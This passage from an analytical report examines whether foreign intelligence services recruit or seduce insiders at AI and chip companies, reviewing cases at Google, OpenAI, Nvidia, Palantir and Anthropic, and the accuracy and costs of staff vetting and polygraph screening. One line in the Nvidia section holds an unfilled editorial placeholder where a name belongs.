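Mulvenon has studied Chinese espionage for decades, and people in his position may well notice a pattern before a court does. But neither of the incidents he described at first hand involved a seduction. One was a set of messages that could have come from romance-baiting scammers. The other involved two women at a door in Virginia, who could have been spies or people interested in Chinese investment.

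No one can check the account of the aerospace marriage, which makes it much weaker evidence. The official gave no name, and the article identified no criminal charge, stolen file or victim at an AI company. In David Slater's case, by comparison, prosecutors had the messages in which his correspondent asked for secrets.

Mulvenon's employer also sells advice about the danger he was describing. This is a reason to ask for supporting evidence, but not to assume that he made anything up, since people who know about espionage often earn their living from it. Together, the claims make romantic approaches to technology workers somewhat more credible, but they provide no basis for calling them common. The claims could also do harm if they led a company to treat every Chinese or Russian woman who married an engineer as a suspect.

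### Cheaper ways to get the same secrets

A sceptic could accept that intelligence services want AI secrets but doubt that they would use seduction to get them. Courtship takes months or years and may produce nothing. Intelligence services have other methods that are faster, safer or available for anyone to buy.

Foreign intelligence services can also hack AI companies instead of recruiting insiders. A hacker can work from home, whereas an officer who meets an engineer abroad can end up in prison, as Yanjun Xu did. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the price of an unknown software flaw at between $10,000 and $2.5 million, depending on the system it affects. RAND notes that a state that already has the tools and staff pays much less for each additional attack. The state may also be able to use the same flaw against several companies, but a recruited insider is useful only for what that person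 can reach. RAND's experts rated foreign services slightly more likely to succeed through social engineering or unknown flaws (a score of 5) than through bribery (a score of 4).

A rival can obtain algorithmic secrets by hiring people who know them, and who can both explain a method and make it work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that former employees may not recognise that some of what they know belongs to their old employer.

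In distillation, the copier opens accounts with an AI company, sends its model many questions, and trains another model on the answers. This requires no contact with staff. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that there was strong evidence that Chinese AI companies were doing this to American models. In April 2026, according to Feith, the White House described industrial-scale campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

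In 2024, RAND's experts gave distillation a score of only 2 for foreign services. RAND noted that the score could change very quickly, and it was rating distillation as a way to obtain the equivalent of stolen weights, whereas many copiers would settle for a good imitation. Even so, the score shows how quickly a careful estimate can become a poor guide to what attackers do.

Waiting may be the cheapest way for an intelligence service to obtain an AI capability. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that once a capability has been demonstrated, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. A service that can legally get a similar model next year has less reason to spend three years building a relationship with an engineer to steal the current one.

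These arguments suggest that intelligence services probably don't usually obtain AI technology through seduction. They are less persuasive against personal recruitment as a whole, because most of it costs far less than a romance. Xu is known to have paid the GE engineer $3,500, well under the lowest price for an unknown software flaw, although that figure excludes the time he and his colleagues spent. Dickson Yeo found his targets with a job advertisement.

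The cheaper methods also differ in what they produce. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in the April memorandum that foreign copiers could not reproduce the full capabilities of American models (reported in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). Outsiders can't distil a model that a company keeps for internal use, because they can't query it. Those who wait instead give up the lead that made the secret valuable.

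Hiring away a company's researcher has a similar limit, because a researcher who leaves stops learning the company's new methods. If algorithms kept improving at the pace that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report for 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed for a given result would fall by three quarters in 16 months. A former employee's knowledge would soon be out of date, while a recruited insider who stayed could keep sending updates. Some researchers will also refuse to join a foreign rival at any salary but might still discuss their work with a friend.

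Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect a real operation to combine several attacks. An insider can make hacking much easier by supplying a password, explaining where the weights are, or saying which alarms the security team ignores. Lena could do any of these things for Daniel without copying a file herself.

A thief has the most reason to spend time and money courting an insider when a company has closed off the other routes to its model weights. If only a few dozen people can reach the weights of an unreleased model, as some of RAND's experts wanted, a thief has fewer possible accomplices, and each is worth more effort. An OC5 operation could easily spare one officer for the work.

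## Reported cases in the AI industry, 2024 to 2026

Besides the RAND specialists' estimates of the risks, a small number of public cases give some idea of what has happened to AI companies. Between 2024 and 2026, prosecutors, journalists and one company's share-offering documents described attempts, or alleged attempts, to gain access to the secrets or staff of five companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic build frontier models, Nvidia designs the chips that many developers use to train theirs, and Palantir sells data-analysis software to customers including armed forces.

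The questions in each case are whether somebody cultivated a relationship with an insider, whether a state directed it, what the insider took, and how much a court has established. Only the Google case has produced a verdict, so most of what follows about the other people involved is allegation.

### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

Feith gave Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, as an example of a compromised insider. Google hired Ding, an engineer, in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres. According to the Justice Department, he began copying confidential documents in May 2022 and continued for about a year. He pasted the contents into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. The original documents never left Google's network, which helped him avoid detection.

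Prosecutors told the jury that he had taken more than 2,000 pages describing Google's custom AI chips, the cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. The trade secrets in the charges did not include model weights, so a company with these documents would have learned a lot about how to build a machine for training frontier models but would not have obtained a model.

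Ding had ties to two Chinese companies and told Google about neither. In June 2022, the chief executive of a Beijing start-up emailed him an offer to become its chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month. Ding spent the following winter in China, where he met investors on the start-up's behalf. By May 2023, he had founded his own AI company and was its chief executive. Google found out after he presented the company at an investor conference in Beijing that November. Prosecutors said a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the door of a Google building in the United States so that he seemed to be at work while he was in China. People readily do such favours for friends, and the colleague may not have known the purpose.

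Ding's first upload came about three weeks before the emailed job offer, so it is doubtful that the offer recruited him. He may have decided on his own to take the files, or he may have had earlier, unrecorded conversations with the start-up. He had plenty of reason to act without a handler, since he hoped to run a company that needed Google's knowledge.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The maximum sentence is 15 years for each espionage count and ten for each theft count. Under American law, economic espionage means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Prosecutors pointed to Ding's application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he would help China reach the international standard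 in computing infrastructure. They also said he had meant to help two organisations that the Chinese government controls. The law does not require anyone in that government to have asked for the files, so the verdict establishes whom Ding meant to benefit but not that an intelligence officer directed him.

His lawyers argued that thousands of Google employees could open the same documents and that Google had not protected them as secrets, but the jury was not persuaded. If the lawyers were right about the number of employees, a foreign service that wanted those documents would have had thousands of potential recruits.

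### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, became an engineer at OpenAI in July 2025. Around 30 September 2026, staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI concluded that the recorder had been there for about two days. Police arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him.

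Prosecutors charged him with one count of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets. He has pleaded not guilty.

Alfozan had no authority to enter the room or attend meetings there. Company leaders used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. A microphone there could pick up algorithmic secrets and a good deal about strategy, but it could not copy a model.

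*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes the evidence in the FBI's affidavit. About six weeks before the recorder appeared, Alfozan allegedly asked OpenAI's internal AI assistant which meeting rooms held six or more people and where outside partners usually met. In the last week of September, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask for help building a continuous audio recorder with an encrypted memory card. The FBI says this account and Alfozan's own shared technical identifiers. Prosecutors have not charged his wife.

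Cameras elsewhere in the office recorded Alfozan near the room on ten days in September. The room had no camera when the recorder was planted. OpenAI had installed one by 5 October, when it filmed him checking behind the television. Some later reports, including KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*, say the recorder was planted on 5 October, but staff had found it by then. On 5 October, security staff also searched a bag left in a printer room and found Alfozan's wallet, his identity card and a second recording board.

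OpenAI could not recover or decrypt any files from the memory card, and in October the FBI did not know whether the device had captured a conversation. But on 25 November prosecutors told the court that investigators had found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, at least one of them involving representatives of a foreign government, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). Prosecutors also described AI-generated transcripts, which they say Alfozan had sorted by date and content, and said that many of the recorded discussions might contain trade secrets.

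If the evidence at trial supports this, the case will involve a systematic collection of OpenAI's private discussions. A week before the new allegations, Constantin (2026) reported in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* that OpenAI said it had found no proof that Alfozan took source code or customer data.

#### The alleged Saudi contacts

Prosecutors say Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him to a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. Alfozan allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. Newsday's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026), which gives this account, adds that prosecutors had not said what he might have wanted to do with the recordings. According to Focal News, the royal contact told Alfozan in May 2026 that Saudi Arabia needed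 him more than the United States did, and he replied "100". Prosecutors also say he was in touch with the Saudi communications ministry.

These messages could all have come from an ordinary job offer. Saudi Arabia is trying to build an AI industry, and an engineer with Alfozan's background would be an obvious person to recruit. The published allegations do not include a request that he record anything. He might have been gathering material for a future employer, with or without that employer's knowledge, or the recordings might have had nothing to do with Saudi Arabia. He also might not have planted the recorder.

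Prosecutors also cite plane tickets as evidence of Saudi involvement. Alfozan had booked one-way flights to Saudi Arabia for himself, his wife and their newborn son, leaving on 12 October. After his arrest, his wife and son left early on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official bought. The defence says the family had planned to spend his roughly two-month paternity leave in Saudi Arabia, and that he bought the original tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation. His lawyers also say that the official married into his wife's family and that his wife left because of a visa problem, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Wall Street Journal's coverage.

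If the official is a relative, those tickets could be a family favour, and so only weak evidence of the Saudi state's involvement. But prosecutors also allege that the Saudi government paid for earlier tickets for the wife and child, on a flight that was later cancelled. The family connection would not explain that payment. However, a government may help the family of a citizen arrested abroad without having employed that citizen as a spy.

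#### The court's decisions so far

On 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused to release Alfozan. His lawyers had stressed that he had lived in the United States for 15 years, studied at MIT and Berkeley, and was weeks away from a US citizenship interview. Tse asked whether the Saudi government would repay him if he fled and lost his bond.

On 24 November Tse changed his mind and set a bond of $1 million. Alfozan was to put up half, and three longtime friends guaranteed the rest, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He had to wear an ankle monitor. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reported that the judge cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government. The defence, seeking his release, had said prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing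 trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors answered that the defence was wrong to assume the investigation was over, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), which relays a CNBC report.

The next day, prosecutors filed a motion to return him to custody, in which they made their allegation about the dozens of recordings. The court scheduled a hearing on the motion for 3 December, and the trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027. Neither of Tse's rulings settles whether Alfozan spied for anyone, because bail depends mainly on whether the defendant is likely to return for trial.

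Senior officials were less cautious when they announced the arrest. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said it showed why the United States had to win the race to superintelligence, and praised a new presidential task force. These remarks show how seriously the government takes the case, but add no evidence that a foreign state directed it.

### Jensen Huang, Alice Huang and Nvidia

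The case that most resembles a traditional honey trap concerns chips. In early November 2026, the New York Times and the Financial Times reported on a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, a Chinese citizen who is not related to him. She had been an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that had become Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

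On 8 November, [executive's name, pending verification] apologised to his family and colleagues for an extramarital affair. American intelligence agencies judged that the MSS, the Chinese service that employed Yanjun Xu, had probably recruited the woman to target him. According to Feng (2026), in *China is outshining the US at the spy game*, her alleged tasks were to collect intelligence on American AI chips and to influence the rules on exporting them. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry called the spying allegation an unsubstantiated smear.

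He has admitted only to the affair. The claim that Alice Huang worked for the MSS comes from press reports of an unpublished intelligence assessment, in which the agencies judged it only likely. Journalists could not reach her for comment.

She also had a commercial reason to stay close to Nvidia's chief executive, because Megaspeed needed many chips and Nvidia could not always meet demand. She may have had personal reasons too. Feng's article treats the case as proof of China's skill at espionage, which goes well beyond the evidence. An intelligence service could have sent her to meet him, approached her once she knew him, or had nothing to do with her.

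#### What China might have gained

Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe the relationship had exposed national security or company secrets. Nobody has alleged that Alice Huang obtained model weights, and it is not clear that Jensen Huang could have supplied any, since Nvidia's main business is making chips.

Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department official, is less worried about a leak of secrets than about whether the relationship influenced Nvidia's decisions about Megaspeed. Nvidia sold chips to Megaspeed and defended it as a customer after the Commerce Department began investigating whether it was diverting the chips to China. Culper Research, a hedge fund, claimed in May 2026 that the Chinese technology company Alibaba was secretly financing Megaspeed. Culper had bet that Nvidia's shares would fall, so it stood to profit if investors believed the claim.

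Fedasiuk's question matters even if Alice Huang never spoke to an intelligence officer. A chief executive with a secret relationship has a conflict of interest when the other person's company is a major customer under investigation. If the MSS was also involved, it could have gained from a sale he approved or an argument he made to the president, even if he never gave it a document. RAND's list of attacks includes leverage over an organisation, and in this case the leverage would be over its chief executive.

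Jensen Huang argued against American limits on chip exports to China, and the government approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip there in December 2025. His lobbying is very weak evidence that a lover influenced him, because he already had good reason to oppose the limits: looser ones would let Nvidia sell more chips.

#### The resignation and the return

Huang resigned within days of his apology. On 17 November, Nvidia's chair said that the board did not intend to bring him back. Six days later, the board voted unanimously to reinstate him. Nvidia announced that the board was satisfied with his candour and, based on input from senior levels of the American government, confident that his return posed no national security risk.

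President Trump said he had convinced the board to reverse itself (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Nvidia's shares were up by about a third at midday. The board therefore had strong political and financial reasons to take Huang back, and it did so before its investigation had finished. Independent directors are still running that investigation, and Huang has promised to cooperate. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, has reportedly opened a civil inquiry into whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors.

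The reversal suggests that it is difficult to protect a company from its own leader. An employer that suspects an engineer's new friend can move the engineer to other work while it investigates. But when Nvidia's chief executive left, alarmed investors sold shares and the president of the United States took an interest.

### Surveillance of Palantir's staff

In November 2026, American prosecutors charged Igor D'iu, a Russian national, with acting as an agent of Russia and stalking an employee of an American technology company. The indictment does not name the company, but *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) identifies it as Palantir. Ukraine uses Palantir's software in the war with Russia, and D'iu told investigators that his handlers gave this as the reason for the operation.

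D'iu allegedly photographed employees' laptop screens at cafés near the company's offices in Palo Alto. He also carried a laptop and Wi-Fi equipment that his handlers could operate remotely to collect data from any employees nearby. Court documents do not record whether they obtained any data. On other occasions he posed as a food delivery driver and knocked on doors to confirm who lived there. Police became involved when a woman called for help after he followed her by car for nearly 30 miles from the office. He told them he had wanted to ask her on a date.

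None of the reported allegations describes an attempt to recruit anyone at the company. The files his handlers sent him are the part of the case closest to recruitment. They contained the home addresses, relatives and career histories of specific employees, including one executive, and assessments of each person's "strengths and weaknesses". An officer assessing potential recruits would want this information, but it would be just as useful to someone who wanted to break into a home network or to frighten or harm an employee.

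The handlers recruited D'iu himself through Telegram and paid him $45,000 in cash, according to the charges. The FBI sees the case as part of a growing Russian reliance on "disposable agents", people whom a service hires for simple tasks and considers expendable. Tailing a frightened woman down a motorway will not win an engineer's trust, but an agent like D'iu can find out where engineers live and which café they like, and a more patient officer could use that information later. Russia paid him about 13 times what Xu is known to have paid the GE engineer, so it did not choose a crude method to save money.

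### Anthropic's false applicants

Before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Any of these applicants who meant to steal were trying to infiltrate the company themselves, which does not require a friendship with an existing employee.

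Some false applicants do not want to steal anything, and the remote workers whom Rozhavsky described may mainly want the salary. It is unclear from the quoted disclosure how many people applied to Anthropic, whether any were hired, or who sent them.

Anthropic also warned that competitors and people working for states could put pressure on staff after they had joined. This is closer to Lena's situation than the statement about false applicants, but it is weaker evidence because it describes a possibility rather than events that had already happened. A company about to sell shares has good reason to list everything that might go wrong, because investors can sue if it leaves something out. The warning shows that Anthropic takes the risk seriously enough to tell investors, and the hiring of former intelligence officers by Anthropic and OpenAI is further evidence of concern, but neither shows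 that anyone has tried to pressure staff.

### Business relationships and stolen weights

Nobody has shown or alleged that an outsider obtained a frontier model's weights through a cultivated relationship in any of these five cases. The RAND reports and the testimony to Congress contain no example either. These are only a handful of public sources, and a theft could have gone undetected or been kept secret. Still, a claim that spies have already obtained a frontier model by seducing or befriending insiders would need evidence from other sources.

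The relationships in these cases are mostly commercial. A start-up offered Ding a senior post, a royal contact allegedly offered Alfozan a place in a new venture, and Alice Huang represented a customer. Xu and Dickson Yeo similarly used lecture fees and consulting work. Commercial relationships make the problem harder for employers because researchers at AI companies receive job offers all the time, and it would be impractical to treat each one as an approach by a foreign service.

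Job offers also make it harder to distinguish a recruited insider from a volunteer. If a foreign start-up offered Lena a job, she might take files so that she would be better received there. Investigators would find no instruction to steal, but she would not have taken the files without the offer. Ding's case may have been somewhat like this after June 2022, though not before.

The evidence is weakest on whether a state directed the people involved. Prosecutors allege this outright only against D'iu, who was not an employee. The jury found that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state, the intelligence agencies think Alice Huang probably worked for it, and Alfozan's prosecutors have described contacts with Saudi officials without charging him as an agent. A company cannot wait for an answer before it acts, because the documents Ding took were lost whether a ministry had asked for them or he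 only wanted to be a chief executive.

Four of the five cases became public within about six weeks in the autumn of 2026. Foreign services may have increased their efforts as AI companies became more important. But the FBI and the companies were also looking harder for such cases, Anthropic had to publish a filing because it was selling shares, and journalists had become more interested in the subject. Five cases are too few to separate these explanations.

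| Case | Cultivated relationship? | State direction? | What the person took | What is proved, alleged or denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | A start-up offered him a job, but he had already begun copying | Not shown; the jury found that he meant to benefit China | More than 2,000 pages on chips and data-centre software; no weights among the charged secrets | A jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026 |
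| Alfozan, OpenAI | Prosecutors allege repeated job offers from a member of the Saudi royal family | Not charged; prosecutors allege contacts with Saudi officials | Allegedly dozens of recordings; OpenAI found no proof that he took source code | He pleaded not guilty; trial due in January 2027 |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | He admitted an affair; whether she cultivated him for China is unproven | US intelligence thinks it likely; Beijing denies it | Nothing shown; the concern is influence over chip sales and export rules | No court has ruled; inquiries continue |
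| D'iu, Palantir | None alleged | Prosecutors allege that Russia directed and paid him | Photographs of laptop screens; unclear whether he collected any other data | Charged in November 2026 |
| False applicants, Anthropic | None; they sought jobs under false identities | Not stated | Nothing reported | Anthropic disclosed the attempts to investors |

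## Vetting staff before and after hiring: accuracy and costs

Lena had never met Daniel when her company hired her, so even the most thorough background check would have cleared her. Checks on identity and past jobs can still stop some infiltrators, and checks on finances and personal ties can reveal pressures that a recruiter might later exploit. A company has to weigh these benefits against the innocent people it will wrongly suspect and the good researchers who will choose to work elsewhere.

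### What a private employer can check

Most technology companies rely on commercial background checks. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that these typically cover only criminal records and past employment. They can reveal that an applicant invented a work history, but not that the applicant has severe debts or a friend in a foreign intelligence service.

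Employment law restricts how a company can investigate someone further. Most frontier AI companies are headquartered in California, where an employer that hires an outside firm to prepare an investigative report on someone must say in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the person request a copy. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. His concern is fair when the candidate is a spy, but innocent applicants far outnumber spies, and one whom the investigator has confused with somebody else needs to see the report to correct it.

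Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese article on the hiring of spy-catchers in Silicon Valley, reports that the chief security officer of Verkada, a security-camera company, wants much more thorough vetting at businesses whose work touches national security. He suggests checking applicants' social ties, finances and social media, giving a polygraph test where necessary, and checking finances regularly after hiring. But in the United States, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers to ask for a lie-detector test, with narrow exceptions such as the investigation of a particular theft.

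AI companies disclose little about their own vetting. Constantin reported that Anthropic told the Financial Times its vetting was strict, but that description doesn't specify what it checks. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) cites figures from the data firm Revelio Labs showing that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine, and Nvidia hired 16. One OpenAI advertisement asked for a government security clearance and at least eight years of investigative experience, according to Huxiu. Companies are spending more on the problem, but the number of investigators they hire doesn't show how many dangerous or harmless applicants they turn away.

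### What a government clearance adds

The American government can ask much more of the people it trusts with secrets. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, describes up to six steps. An agency makes a conditional job offer and sponsors the applicant, who fills in a detailed questionnaire and may have to give fingerprints. The agency runs an initial set of database checks. An investigator then verifies the answers, searches further records and, for more sensitive posts, interviews the applicant and people who know them. A trained adjudicator decides whether to approve the applicant. Anyone approved is then subject to automated checks, known as continuous vetting, for as long as they hold the post. In some cases, an applicant who lies can face legal penalties as well as lose the job.

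Adjudicators decide on security clearances using 13 guidelines known as SEAD 4, in force since 2017. Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it. Three are directly relevant to recruitment through relationships.

Under the guideline on *foreign influence*, adjudicators ask whether a relative, friend, housemate or business interest could divide a person's loyalties or expose them to pressure. They consider how close the tie is and which country it involves. They give a lot of weight to a brother who works for a hostile government and very little to an old classmate who sends a card at New Year.

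The *financial* guideline covers unpaid debts, gambling and unexplained wealth. Debts that follow an illness, divorce or job loss count for less if the person has dealt with them responsibly.

*Sexual behaviour* is a concern if it is criminal, shows poor judgement or leaves someone open to blackmail. Adjudicators are not allowed to hold a person's sexual orientation against them. They worry more about a secret affair than one the spouse knows about, because a recruiter could threaten to reveal the secret. John Vassall could not have protected himself through disclosure in 1954, because he would have lost his job and possibly his freedom.

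These guidelines focus on weaknesses that a recruiter could exploit, so they are better suited to detecting recruitment through bribery or blackmail than through friendship. Blackmail is now almost never a motive among American spies who are caught. Lena has no debts, secret affair or relatives abroad, and she would be unlikely to lose a clearance over a resentful remark about her manager.

Most AI researchers could not get a security clearance, because an applicant needs a government sponsor and a job that requires classified information. Model weights, though valuable, are not normally classified. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) may give companies another way to vet staff. It gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days from June 2026 to develop security partnerships with willing AI companies. These partnerships might include help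 with personnel vetting.

Just Security suggests that under such an arrangement the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access. This would avoid the difficulty Lyons described, and the company would benefit from intelligence it could never gather itself. The employee would be worse off, because they could lose access to their work over a report that neither they nor their employer had read.

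### What the highest security levels require

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel and communications among the measures for protecting algorithmic secrets at the top two of their five levels. They warn that companies might not manage some of these measures without government help. In *AI Security Priorities*, specialists ranked enhanced background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not include them in their ten most important priorities.

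The most detailed plan for private vetting is in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). They work for a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Under the draft, a company assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how much access the job gives to the most sensitive models and the infrastructure that protects them.

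| Tier | Checks | Duties, added to those of the tiers below |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1, ordinary corporate access | A "Private SF-86" disclosure form; rescreening every 18 months | A confidentiality agreement and an acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | The same form | No new duties |
| SenL-3 | The same form | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | The form, plus interviews with the employee and referees | Two-person authorisation; notice of travel |
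| SenL-5, custodians of model weights | The form and interviews; rescreening every 13 months | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

The government uses the SF-86 questionnaire for clearances. A private version asks for similar disclosures, but the company can check the answers only against sources a private business may lawfully use. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and leave open whether it can ever be good enough for SL5 without government involvement.

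Their draft also demands a lot from people who pose little risk, since even staff on the lowest tier must fill in the disclosure form. Under the Just Security proposal, most employees would have only their immigration status checked and their names compared with government watch lists. People who query unreleased models or test for dangerous capabilities would face a review of their foreign contacts, and only the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face something like a clearance investigation. The difference matters for a company with thousands of employees, because each additional investigation could lead to a false accusation.

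### Why most of the people flagged are innocent

Suppose an AI company has 5,000 staff, of whom five are recruited insiders. It uses a check that catches 80 per cent of recruited insiders and wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent people. The check would flag four of the five insiders, along with about 250 innocent people. About one in 64 of the people flagged would be a recruited insider.

When the base rate, the share of recruited insiders among all staff, is one in a thousand, even a small error rate can produce far more false positives (innocent people whom the check flags) than real cases. If the company could cut its error rate to 0.1 per cent and still catch 80 per cent of recruits, it would flag about five innocent people and four recruited insiders, and an investigator could reasonably look hard at all nine. No vetting method has been shown to come close to that accuracy.

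A second check can help. If the company gives the 254 people another check with the same accuracy, and the two checks make unrelated mistakes, about three recruits and 12 or 13 innocent people remain flagged. In practice the mistakes are likely to be related, because the same fact, such as an engineer having parents in Shanghai, may worry both the person who reads the disclosure form and the interviewer.

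Repeating the original check on everybody makes things worse. If its errors fall at random, a yearly check will put about 40 per cent of innocent employees under suspicion at least once within ten years. If the errors recur for the same people, fewer employees will come under suspicion, but they will come under it every year.

Given these numbers, deep checks make more sense for small groups. If only 50 people can copy the weights, a 5 per cent error rate produces two or three false positives, few enough for a company to handle each case carefully. An intelligence service also has more reason to approach those 50, so the share of recruits among them may be higher. The company would miss a recruit outside the group, such as someone who knows its training methods but can't reach the weights.

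The harm a false positive does depends on how the company responds. Having 250 short conversations about debts or foreign travel would be a nuisance, but suspending 250 people would ruin careers and probably the company's research as well.

### The polygraph

The polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions, on the theory that lying produces a measurable reaction. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council's review of the evidence, includes a base-rate example with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. For this example, the council assumed a more accurate test than it thought likely in real screening.

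If examiners set the threshold to catch eight of the ten spies, 1,598 innocent employees also fail. If they set it to protect innocent employees, only 39 of them fail, but eight spies pass. Halving these figures makes them comparable with those for the company of 5,000.

| Check, applied to 5,000 staff | Recruits found, out of 5 | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a recruit |
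|---|---|---|---|
| Invented check, 5% error rate | 4 | 250 | 1 in 64 |
| Invented check, 0.1% error rate | 4 | 5 | 4 in 9 |
| Polygraph, set to catch most spies | 4 | 799 | 1 in 200 |
| Polygraph, set to spare the innocent | 1 | 20 | 1 in 20 |

Later research has not strengthened the case for using the polygraph to screen staff. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar reviewed newer studies in 2019 and concluded that the quality of the research had changed little and that the council's conclusions still stood. A 2021 analysis by Honts, Thurber and Handler was more favourable, but it covered tests in which examiners ask about a particular event, such as whether someone stole money from a safe. An examiner screening staff has no such event to ask about, and asks more generally whether the person has ever had dealings with a foreign intelligence service.

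Aldrich Ames passed two CIA polygraph tests while spying for Moscow, and Ana Montes passed one while spying for Cuba. Supporters of polygraphs say the test deters some people and frightens others into confessing, whether or not it can detect a lie. That may well be true, but an employer can get similar benefits from a firm interview, and is less likely to treat passing an interview as proof of innocence.

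### People change after they are hired

A background check describes a person on the day of the check, and circumstances can change quickly. Vassall went from lonely clerk to Soviet agent in less than two years in Moscow. The British government need only formally review the common clearance for secret work after ten years, and its highest ordinary clearance can run for seven, according to *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover*, a commentary by Paul Martin for the British defence think tank RUSI. Backlogs often make the wait longer.

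The United States used to reinvestigate people every five to ten years too. It has now enrolled all federal employees, contractors and service members in continuous vetting, which searches databases for signs of risk in seven categories: terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit, public records and matters specific to an agency. Walsh and colleagues note that people must also update their questionnaire every five years and report certain life changes themselves.

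This is a clear improvement, but a friendship leaves few traces in a database. Margarete Höke's journeys to Copenhagen might have looked odd if anyone had compared them with her payments. The GE engineer's visit to Nanjing would have appeared as foreign travel, just like his other visits to his family. Lena's coffees with Daniel would appear nowhere, and the money for her research review would look like any other freelance fee. A private company sees even less, because it can't search the government's records of travel and suspicious payments. To compensate, the SL5 draft calls for rescreening staff every 13 to 18 months, though a patient recruiter could make a lot of progress between screenings.

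Martin raises the more basic concern that nobody has good evidence about what to look for. He writes that some personnel security guides contain long lists of warning signs that appear to rest on little more than guesswork. If he is right, running the checks more often may produce wrong results sooner without improving accuracy.

### Checks on executives

The people with the most valuable knowledge often face the weakest checks. A security recruiter quoted by Huxiu says security teams have no veto and executives do as they please. A former head of security at ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, estimates that 90 per cent of companies ignore the risk that a spy will get close to an executive. His estimate is not based on a survey, but the Nvidia case makes it plausible. Nvidia spent nearly $4 million on Jensen Huang's physical safety in its 2026 financial year, but that kind of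 protection does not prevent an executive from having an affair with a spy.

Ma reports that Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that an executive may already be too attached to the other person to take a warning from security staff seriously. O'Neill wants companies to give other people a way to intervene. Independent directors are the obvious candidates, since a security chief who reports to the chief executive is badly placed to investigate him.

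Sorting jobs by their access to models could leave this gap open. A chief executive who has no access to the weights might be placed in one of the SL5 draft's lower tiers, yet he can approve a sale, choose a business partner or argue for a change in export rules. A company that worries about influence as well as theft should put its leaders in a high tier because of the decisions they make.

### Delay and intrusion

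Vetting delays hiring, and AI companies are reluctant to wait. Britain's National Audit Office criticised the government's vetting service in 2023, and Martin describes clearances and renewals that take months. A rival that vetted less thoroughly could have the same applicant working within weeks. Companies can reduce the delay by letting people start on less sensitive work before vetting is finished. Some American agencies issue interim clearances for the same reason, and the SL5 draft permits provisional access with extra safeguards.

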